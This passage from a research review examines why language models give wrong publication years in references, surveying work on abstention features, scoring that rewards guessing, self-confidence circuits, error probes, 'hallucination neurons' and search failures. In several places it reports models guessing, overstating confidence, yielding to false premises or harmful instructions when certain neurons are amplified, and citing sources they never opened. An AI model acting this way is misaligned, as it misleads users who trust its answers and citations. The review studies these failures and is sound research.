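The features that Lindsey and colleagues traced respond to whether a name is familiar, but a model can recognise a paper without reliably knowing its date. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model gets two facts about it right, even if it gets others wrong. If these features treat papers as they treat films and people, a well-known title would suppress the model's tendency to decline to answer, even when it is guessing the year.

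Timing is another obstacle to expressing doubt. The graphs for Batkin and Batson explain the first token of an apology, but a model writing a reference has usually committed to an author, and often to a title and journal, before it reaches the year. After "Moreau, L. (201" it can write hardly anything except a digit. Its last chance to abstain comes at the opening bracket, where some citation styles allow "n.d." for "no date". That would be a poor way to express doubt, though, because it means the work is undated.

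The beginning of a reply seems to matter most. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) identifies a direction in the late layers of Qwen3-1.7B that separates cases where the model is about to refuse from cases where it is about to answer wrongly. Kazei took 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and pushed the residual stream along this direction at the last token of the prompt. When the push was nearly as large as the residual stream vector itself, 97% of the replies opened the way the model's refusals do, typically with "As of", but only 30% were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question.

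Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing any internal values, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and the model often guesses even after opening that way. Pushing the internal values the opposite way along the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, while questions the model had answered correctly stayed correct at least 93% of the time. If a reply that begins as a refusal so often ends in an answer, a doubt that arises halfway through a reference is even less likely to keep the model from giving a year, although Kazei's experiment didn't involve references.

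Declining is not the default in every model. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including obscure ones about events before the end of its training data. It got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and almost all of those questions mentioned a year. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, the reverse of the account for Claude and Gemma 2. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer. The default probably depends on post-training. A model like Qwen3-1.7B would be unlikely to decline a question about the date of an obscure paper from 2017.

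A model can also detect that something is unfamiliar without acting on it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model that was asked questions such as what the capital of Norlandia, an invented country, is. The paper reports that a single internal direction perfectly separated invented names from real ones. But that direction lowered the scores of the tokens that begin a refusal, and a much stronger tendency to repeat the name dominated the output. After the Norlandia question, the model gave "Nor" a probability of about 99%.

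The circuit could still influence a year without making the model decline. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature causes the later-layer attention heads that normally extract facts about a name to attend to it less. If a paper's title activated this feature, the model would draw less on what it had stored about the paper, and its general bias towards certain years would have more influence. The feature that leads to an apology at the start of a reply might therefore make a wrong year more likely in the middle of one. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies changed such features while a model was writing a year.

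Comparing two prompts would show whether the year's position in the reply matters. One would ask directly for the year of Moreau's paper, so that the reply could begin with a refusal, and the other would ask for a full reference. If a model declines the first but gives a year in response to the second, the reference format has led it to state a date it would otherwise have withheld. The test needs no access to a model's internals. Models can decline to supply a reference, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in more than half of the cases in Topaz and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show whether they would supply a reference and leave out only the year.

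### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to leave out doubtful years, but developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores favour guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting doubt.

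A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only above some level of confidence t, the test should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t)

In the worked example from the opening section, the model gives 2017 a probability of 57%. The table shows the model's expected score if it prints that year, compared with 0 if it leaves the year out.

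| Penalty for a wrong year | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for printing 2017 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.57 | Print it |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.14 | Print it |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.72 | Leave it out |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.30 | Leave it out |

Rao and Callison-Burch's test does not penalize wrong years, so a model that included every year it was unsure of would score higher than one that left those years out.

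Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that the credit is minimal. They also report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, even though it was less reliable. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors.

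To show how the scoring discourages caution, they gave four models from 2025 a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
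|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced both the errors and the accuracy of every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried.

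The experiment also showed that better scoring alone isn't enough, because a penalty works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, the four models without the safeguard scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough.

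The scoring argument explains why guessing would survive post-training, but it isn't evidence that scores caused any particular wrong date. The researchers changed the instructions and the scoring, not the training. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often each leaves out a year. Pretraining already produces guesses without any such reward, as the answer "Pickleball" shows, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that some of those guesses will be wrong when the facts are rare.

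### Confidence in its own answer

A user can still ask the model afterward how sure it is of the year. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the computation behind such confidence ratings in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The model first answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and asked for the rating again. They measured the change by comparing the logits of high ratings, such as 85, with those of low ones, such as 15.

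The researchers traced only the errors for which the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. The responsible parts were mostly feed-forward blocks and a few attention heads in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same on three sets of questions. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing those connections in either model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

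The most telling result comes from a control on Qwen, in which the researchers replaced wrong answers with four different substitutes. One such answer gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect" instead of "politician".

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
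| The right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the model's answer was replaced with a true one or a false one. In these cases, the circuit raises confidence in whatever the model itself answered. It shared only about three of its ten most important components with the circuit that retrieves the facts.

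Weakening the circuit brought the models' confidence ratings closer to their actual accuracy. On one set of questions, the average gap between the two fell from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. A standard statistical correction of the ratings, which doesn't change the network, reduced the gap to 0.008. But a model can close the gap by lowering its confidence in every answer, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lower scores on every reference would better match the model's overall accuracy, but they wouldn't show a reader which years to check.

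### Signals that appear after the answer

Other experiments suggest that models do assess their answers, although not before giving them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found directions in the residual stream that correspond to high and low confidence, and pushed the stream along them at different positions. Pushing just before the answer or at its first token did not affect the confidence the model later stated, but pushing at the answer's last token or at the line break that follows did.

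The user's request for a rating comes after the line break, so the model must assess its answer automatically and store the result. To check that the line break holds an assessment and not just a copy of the answer, the researchers moved its internal values between questions. Values from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the stated confidence in a low-confidence one.

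A follow-up paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this signal helps a model catch its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. Shown its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Given a second attempt, it changed nearly all the answers it had identified as wrong, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

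The signal at the line break contained information missing from the model's stated confidence. Among wrong answers, a probe on this signal predicted which ones the model would flag with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. Token probabilities alone were no better than chance. The probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (AUC 0.61), while the model's stated confidence and other outputs did not.

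The researchers tested whether the signal matters for catching errors by scrambling the answer's tokens, which almost eliminated the model's ability to catch them. Restoring only the values at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing those values in a normal run made no difference, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. This is another case in which redundancy makes it hard to trace a behavior to a single component.

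### Whether the two accounts conflict

These results conflict on what stated confidence represents. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it reflects an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while Zhao, He and colleagues describe a circuit that hardly responds to whether the answer is true. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since both teams also found their effects in Qwen2.5 7B.

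Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their choice of cases. Zhao, He and colleagues selected confident errors where the right answer made the model less confident. They separately traced the errors where the right answer made it more confident, and found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the main one. The main circuit therefore describes failures of self-assessment, which fits the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma approved. Kumaran and colleagues looked at all the answers, including the errors that Gemma caught.

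The two teams also examined different positions in the text. Kumaran and colleagues' signal forms just after the answer, while Zhao, He and colleagues traced the final position, where the model is about to state a number. A model might assess its answer reasonably well just after giving it, then inflate the rating at the final position. That would explain why the probe at the line break outperformed the stated confidence, but neither team has tested this. Running the probe on Zhao, He and colleagues' selected errors would show whether the model loses the information on the way to the rating or never had it.

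Gemma's apparent skill at rejecting wrong answers may come partly from a preference for its own answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that the model was better at rejecting wrong answers when someone else had supplied them, but a model that tended to reject any answer it didn't write would show the same result. This preference can't explain everything, because Gemma rejected unrelated answers much more reliably than plausible ones. But the experiment included no right answers that the model hadn't produced itself, so it can't show how much the preference contributed.

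If a model assesses a year as it assessed these trivia answers, the signal comes only after the model has written the last digit, and the format of a reference leaves no place to correct it. A model that first drafts the reference in its written reasoning could use the signal to revise the draft, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to do something like this.

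A researcher could use Moreau's paper for a simple test of whether the model's confidence rating contains any information about the date. The researcher would ask the model to rate its confidence in the reference with the year it gave, 2018, then with the correct year, 2017, and then with 2016, which is equally plausible. Lower ratings for both 2017 and 2016 would show only a bias toward its own answer. Evidence that the model held the correct date would require it to rate the correct year above the equally plausible wrong one across many papers.

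## Probes and neurons that signal a wrong citation

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular year is right, but its internal values may be a better one. Kumaran and colleagues found a useful signal in those values just after a model's answers to trivia questions. Chen and colleagues looked for a similar signal in references, in the most direct study so far of wrong citation fields inside a language model. They trained probes to detect a wrong field, identified the neurons that best predicted it, and changed those neurons to see whether the citations got better or worse.

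### Labelling 108,000 references

Chen and colleagues gave nine open models 50 computer-science topics and asked for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on each topic in eight citation styles. Each model wrote about 12,000 references without web search.

Their software looked up each reference in OpenAlex, using the DOI if there was one. Otherwise, it searched for the title and chose among the ten best matches by title, first author and closeness of the year. References that didn't fully match went to GPT-5.4-mini, which searched the web and could overrule the first result. This second step dealt with papers that have two correct years, as when a model cited a preprint and OpenAlex listed the published version. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

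The table shows the share of correct fields in lists of 15 references.

| Field | Qwen2.5-32B | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 3.4% to 13.3% |
| Venue | 38.6% | 12.5% to 38.6% |
| Title | 40.2% | 10.9% to 40.2% |
| Year | 40.6% | 21.5% to 40.6% |
| DOI | 53.5% | 6.4% to 53.5% |
| Whole reference | 8.0% | 0.4% to 8.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that every model had more trouble with authors than with venues, and more with venues than with titles and years. But in their results, a 14-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 12.5% of venues right and only 10.9% of titles. Accuracy was lower in longer lists, with Mistral Small 24B getting 45.5% of years right in lists of five references and 33.6% in lists of 15. Within a list, accuracy was highest for the first two references, then dropped and levelled off.

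The label "wrong year" in this study presumably covers every year given for an invented paper, as well as wrong years for real papers. Qwen2.5-32B got about as many titles wrong as years, so many of its wrong years probably belong to papers that don't exist.

The DOI results also cast doubt on the labels. Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, so at least 13 references in every 100 combined a correct DOI with a wrong title. This is probably because the software started from the DOI. If the model attached one paper's DOI to another paper's title, the software would have compared the year with the wrong record. The web search may have caught some of these cases.

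### Rereading a finished reference

Chen and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B for the internal analysis because it wrote the best references. They fed each reference back into the model with tags around the fields, in the order title, authors, venue, year and DOI. At each layer, they recorded the residual stream at the tokens of one field and trained a probe to predict whether that field was wrong. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the other 20%, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising which topics had more errors.

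| Field | AUC | Layer with the highest AUC (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.935 at its peak | 46 |
| Title | 0.888 at its peak | 64 |
| DOI | About 0.878 throughout | 48 |
| Year | 0.830 at its peak | 2 |
| Venue | About 0.824 throughout | 4 |

An AUC of 0.83 means that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong year a higher score than a randomly chosen right year 83% of the time. The AUCs for all five fields were well above chance, so the model's internal values contain information about errors.

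The model may not have had this information when it wrote the year. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model has committed to an error before it prints anything, but they ran their probes on the year's tokens in a completed reference. In the Moreau example, the model chooses the last digit after reading "201". When it rereads the reference, it has also read the "8" and can compare 2018 with the title and the author. The probes may be detecting an assessment that forms only after the answer, as in Kumaran and colleagues' tests. The reread text also leaves out the user's request, so the probes can't detect any influence of a word like "recent".

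A probe on the token just before the year's first digit would be a better test, because the year isn't yet in the text. Chen and colleagues do not report such a probe.

### What a probe could learn from the digits

The year was the only field whose signal weakened with depth. Its AUC was highest at layer 2 and had fallen to 0.790 by layer 62, while the probes for authors did best in the middle of the network. The model has processed the text very little by layer 2. In Hochman and colleagues' tests on the smaller Qwen3 8B, the model didn't finish gathering stored information about a person until about layer 8. The year probe may therefore rely largely on the wording of the reference, including the digits.

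Xu and colleagues' results for invented papers suggest that recent years are more often wrong in references that models write. A probe could therefore predict errors from the printed year alone. In the invented example below, wrong years tend to be later than right ones.

| Printed year | Share of right years | Share of wrong years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | 40% | 10% |
| 2016 to 2019 | 40% | 30% |
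| 2020 or later | 20% | 60% |

For a randomly chosen wrong year and right year, the wrong one is in a later group 60% of the time and in the same group 28% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74. A probe could get this score without any information about the papers.

The printed year probably explains only part of the result. Qwen splits a year into single digits and the probe scores each token separately, so at the first digit, which is nearly always a 2, the probe has no access to the rest of the year. But attention in the first two layers may have brought in the journal's name or a word from the title, which also indicate how much the model has learned about an area.

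*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes checking for this by training a second classifier on the wording alone and treating its score as the floor that a probe has to beat. It tests probes by Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's internal values separates true statements from false ones. The floor was close to chance on most of their datasets. A wording classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 0.97, so those probes must have detected more than wording. Chen and colleagues give no such floor. Setting one for probes of citation years would take two classifiers, one that sees only the printed year and another that sees the whole reference as text.

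Results from probes on early layers also call for more caution than results from later ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes got nearly everything backwards between layers 4 and 10 (AUC close to 0), and only probes from the middle layers handled both types. The early probes may have responded to words that often occur together, such as a city and its country, which appear in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A probe for years at layer 2 could similarly be detecting unusual combinations of year and journal.

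### Whether the fields share a signal

Chen and colleagues also tested each probe on the other fields. For example, they tested whether a probe for wrong authors could detect wrong years from the year's tokens. The probes' AUC was 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 on their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model represents both errors in a similar way. A probe for authors is trained on name tokens and never on digits, so it could fail on years either way. The separation was also weaker in Mistral Small 24B, the only other model tested, where probes transferred noticeably better between fields.

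Research on truthfulness probes has run into the same difficulty. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and don't transfer reliably, and that combining several probes didn't solve the problem. It concludes that models have several task-dependent representations of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

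*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain how both results can hold. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the others. Probes trained on sycophantic answers didn't, and probes trained on one type of lying scored about 0.28, worse than guessing. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset. Separately trained probes can therefore fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, because each may learn a direction that works only for its own data.

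The same might be true of references. Someone could test this by training a single probe on all five fields and comparing it with the separate ones. If it did nearly as well on years as the probe trained only on years, the separate probes' low scores on each other's fields would no longer be good evidence of separate mechanisms.

### From 1.77 million neurons to 129

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons that predict errors. They measured each neuron with a score called CETT, which compares the size of its contribution with the output of its whole layer's feed-forward block:

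CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is the fixed vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, y is the block's total output, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If a is 0.5, w has length 2 and y has length 20, the score is 0.05.

CETT measures how much a neuron adds but not in which direction. A neuron that pushes the last digit towards "7" gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards "8". The scores for a block can also add up to more than 1, because the neurons' vectors partly cancel.

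For each reference, the researchers averaged every neuron's score over the tokens of one field. They then selected neurons in several steps:

1. They trained a classifier to predict from all 1,769,472 scores whether the field was wrong. An elastic-net penalty on its weights pushed most of them to zero and encouraged related neurons to share the rest.
2. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier chose more than 60% of the time.
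3. They kept only neurons with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution made an error more likely.

The selection procedure left 129 neurons for the year, 224 for the title, 78 for authors, 51 for the venue and 30 for the DOI. When the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated it, no neuron passed.

The shuffling test shows that the selection wasn't due to chance, but not that the neurons respond to errors. A neuron that is most active on recent years would predict errors in every half of the data if recent years are more often wrong. Such neurons are common. By Li and colleagues' figures, a model of this size could have 12,000 to 30,000 neurons that respond more strongly to years than to other numbers, mostly in the middle and late layers. Of the 129 neurons for wrong years, 84% are also in those layers. Nobody has reported how many of the 129 are on Li and colleagues' list,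 although both studies used the same family of models.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out whether these neurons cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied their activations by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4 while the model wrote new references. To save computing time, they used only ten topics, two citation styles and five references per request, or about 100 references for each setting. They reported the accuracy of every field whichever neurons they changed, but this table shows only the year.

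| Neurons changed | Switched off | Halved | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year (129) | 46.5% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| Title (224) | 54.5% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 10.6% |
| Authors (78) | 45.4% | 46.3% | 55.1% | 33.0% |
| Venue (51) | 40.2% | 50.5% | 45.3% | 37.9% |
| DOI (30) | 42.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% | 57.7% |

For comparison, 48.5% of the years were correct with no neurons changed and 40.8% with random neurons switched off.

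Quadrupling the year neurons clearly made the dates worse. The percentages of correct years fit 47 of 97 references before the change and 26 of 94 after it. If each reference counts as independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about 7 to 34 percentage points, but the references come from only ten topics, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Switching the year neurons off did not improve the dates. The year was correct in 46.5% of references, which fits 46 out of 99, one fewer than with the neurons left on. With so few references, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 12. Halving the neurons' activations gave 44.3%, also below the starting point.

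Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that suppressing the neurons improves accuracy across fields, though more in some than in others. Compared with no change, switching off a field's own neurons raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles, 6.2 for authors and 0.6 for DOIs, but lowered it by 2.0 for years and 6.1 for venues, for an average gain of about one point. Their statistical test instead compares these results with the random control. Suppression did better than that control on four of the five fields, including years, where the difference was 5.7 points. But the random control made the model worse, so a set of neurons can beat it just by lowering accuracy less. Even this comparison falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

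The random control is also hard to interpret. It has a single set of results for all five fields, although the number of neurons ranges from 30 to 224 across them. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a large effect for so few of the 1.77 million neurons. This may be because the model wrote a new list of references each time. A small change early in a list could lead it to cite different papers, and some papers are easier to date than others.

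The amplification experiment had no random control. Quadrupling the activations of 129 randomly chosen neurons might also have ruined the dates, and the table suggests that the damage isn't specific to the year neurons. Year accuracy fell to 10.6% when the title neurons were quadrupled and to 33.0% when the author neurons were. The highest year accuracy, 57.7%, came from quadrupling the DOI neurons, which were supposed to cause errors. Chen and colleagues point out that only the DOI neurons had this effect, but with about 100 references per setting, some gains of this size would probably occur by chance.

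The experiment therefore supports the claim that amplifying these neurons harms citations. It doesn't show that they produce wrong dates when the model runs normally, or that switching them off would correct any. To test this, a researcher could collect papers that the model misdates and keep the text of each reference fixed up to the wrong digit. If the neurons cause the errors, switching off all 129 should change "2018" to "2017" for Moreau's paper and make similar corrections for many others. As a control, the researcher would also need to switch off and amplify random neurons from the same layers.

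### Hallucination neurons and their origin

Chen and colleagues built on *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used CETT to look for neurons that predict wrong answers to general questions. Gao and colleagues asked six models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, which removed errors caused by random sampling. GPT-4o marked the part of each response that contained the answer, and a sparse classifier then picked out the neurons that contributed most to wrong answers.

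Classifiers using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, called "H-neurons", could often tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they were correct 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The H-neurons also did better on biomedical questions and usually on questions about invented things, though in Llama 3.1 8B they scored 43.1% on the latter, below both chance and the random neurons. The random neurons' fairly good scores suggest that much of the network carries some information about errors.

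Gao and colleagues then asked whether the neurons appear in pretraining or in the later training to follow instructions. They applied each classifier, without retraining it, to its model as it was before instruction tuning. The classifiers still predicted errors better than chance in all six models, with an AUC above 0.86 on trivia questions for the two Mistral models. Instruction tuning changed the H-neurons' weights less than the average neuron's. On a scale where 1 is the least changed and 0.5 is average, the H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

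This fits the other evidence that errors originate in pretraining, including Chen and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning hardly changed the accuracy of years. But it only shows when a signal appears. A neuron could predict errors before instruction tuning without causing any of them, for example because it responds to obscure subjects.

Gao and colleagues explain the neurons' effect on behaviour differently. They suggest that a model answers questions it doesn't know the answer to because it tends to give users what they ask for, which they call over-compliance. When they multiplied the H-neurons' activations by up to 3, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises, such as a question about a cat's feathers, to give up a correct answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. However, some models complied less at intermediate strengths.

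If so, a user who asks for "Moreau's recent paper" might get a recent year partly because the model follows the user's description. None of the tests involved dates, so this is a guess.

### Why suppression does so little

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that turning H-neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination, and two later studies agree. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Switching off the H-neurons in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Tripling their activations had a similarly tiny effect. The paper concludes that the neurons are markers of errors rather than a means of controlling them.

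Vaddi and Vaddi also found that classifiers trained on one subject had an average AUC of 0.783 on that subject but only 0.563 on others. Transfer between law and science worked better, at about 0.7 in both directions. Some classifiers did much worse than chance, including one trained on code that scored 0.210 on moral questions. Gao and colleagues' classifier transferred well from trivia to biomedical questions, but those tests were all question answering. Vaddi and Vaddi's tests included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, so some of the drop in AUC may reflect different types of task rather than different subjects. References differ from trivia at least as much as these tasks do, which is a reason to train detectors on references, as Chen and colleagues did.

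Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search for H-neurons on two small Gemma models and tested how distinctive the selected neurons were. Detection worked again, with an AUC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions for Gemma 3 4B. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in that model had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron.

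If two neurons rise and fall together, a sparse classifier needs only one of them and may pick either. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets of neurons overlapped only moderately. At most a quarter of the original selection ranked near the top in a classifier that spreads weight over related neurons.

Cavus and colleagues also found that switching off the H-neurons ("hallucination neurons") in Gemma 3 4B made it less accurate on trivia. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were switched off. Doubling the H-neurons' activations lowered accuracy too, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues call the suppression effect statistically significant and take it as support for a causal role. The results show that the neurons affect the model's answers, but the model was evidently using them for correct answers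 as well, since it lost accuracy without them.

Correlated neurons could explain the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results. If other neurons in the network are closely correlated with the 129 year neurons, they can still do the same job when the 129 are switched off, so the dates hardly change. Quadrupling the output of the 129 adds something that the other neurons can't cancel, so the dates get worse. Chen and colleagues recognised the problem and designed their selection steps to make the choice of neurons more stable, but those steps don't remove the correlated neurons. A study of the year neurons would need to find those and switch them off too.

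### Whether a neuron has one job

Finding 129 neurons is more useful if researchers can work out what each one does. Most had come to doubt that this was possible, because some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They explained these neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs different concepts into the same ones. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argued that this explanation was largely wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

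His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, in 2023 and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

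These figures depend on how broadly a researcher defines a job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still seem to have more than one meaning. He also doubts that describing what a neuron mostly does can guarantee a complete picture. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay a solid contribution but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a fair comparison, because the two figures come from different models and the older project used much weaker tools.

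Two studies from November 2026 further support the general claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons have few important activations, that short descriptions capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

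That result doesn't show that each neuron has one job, because a neuron can do different things in different texts without ever doing two of them at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. A description of when it is active would have to mention both computer security and the Bible. An automated description that Shone and Dunlap quote doesn't mention John.

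A neuron that makes "8" more likely after "201" might do so for papers on many unrelated subjects. To interpret the 129 year neurons, a researcher would therefore need to examine which tokens each one makes more likely and which references activate it. Some might make recent years more likely in general, and others might respond to a particular field or journal. Chen and colleagues report which layers the neurons are in but don't describe what the neurons do.

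Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If publication dates are also spread across many neurons, switching off a few will rarely change a date, but a researcher could still see what the neurons contribute to a wrong year.

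## Remedies and what they show about the cause

Switching off the neurons that predict wrong years hardly changed the dates, so the available remedies work from outside the network. They also test explanations of the error. If a model gives a wrong year only because it never learned the right one, web search should fix it. If the model makes the error when writing out what it has found, software that copies the year from a database should do better. Training a model to leave out doubtful answers tests whether it can identify them.

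### Why search leaves errors

The three models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested ran a web search for 97.4% of their references, and 84.2% of the fields in those references were correct. Retrieving more sources didn't obviously help. GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 sources per reference, compared with 8 for Gemini, yet Gemini was more accurate. Some errors occur because search finds nothing useful, especially for the newest papers, but models also make mistakes when the right answer is among the results.

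In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. They gave seven model configurations the same ten search results for each question, always including a page with the current answer. The search results raised the models' accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, so missing knowledge caused many of the errors.

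Many of the remaining errors came from models answering without opening a page. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, said yes, and cited PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna relied on the short excerpts in the results list 53.6% of the time. Across the seven configurations, answers that relied on excerpts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page.

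The weakest model also opened the fewest pages, which may explain part of that gap. A separate test on 50 sports claims is better evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3 8B still accepted the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt.

To see why, Walters and colleagues tracked the scores of the old and new clubs through the layers of three open models, using the logit lens and a similar method. The prompt stated the old club, and one version added a Wikipedia page naming the new one. When Qwen3 8B failed, the new club ranked higher early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. In Gemma, the old club was ahead throughout. A model that had learned a preprint's date might give that date in the same way, even with the publisher's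 page in the prompt. But the old club was in the prompt and perhaps also in the model's memory, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The researchers also didn't change any internal values to confirm the cause.

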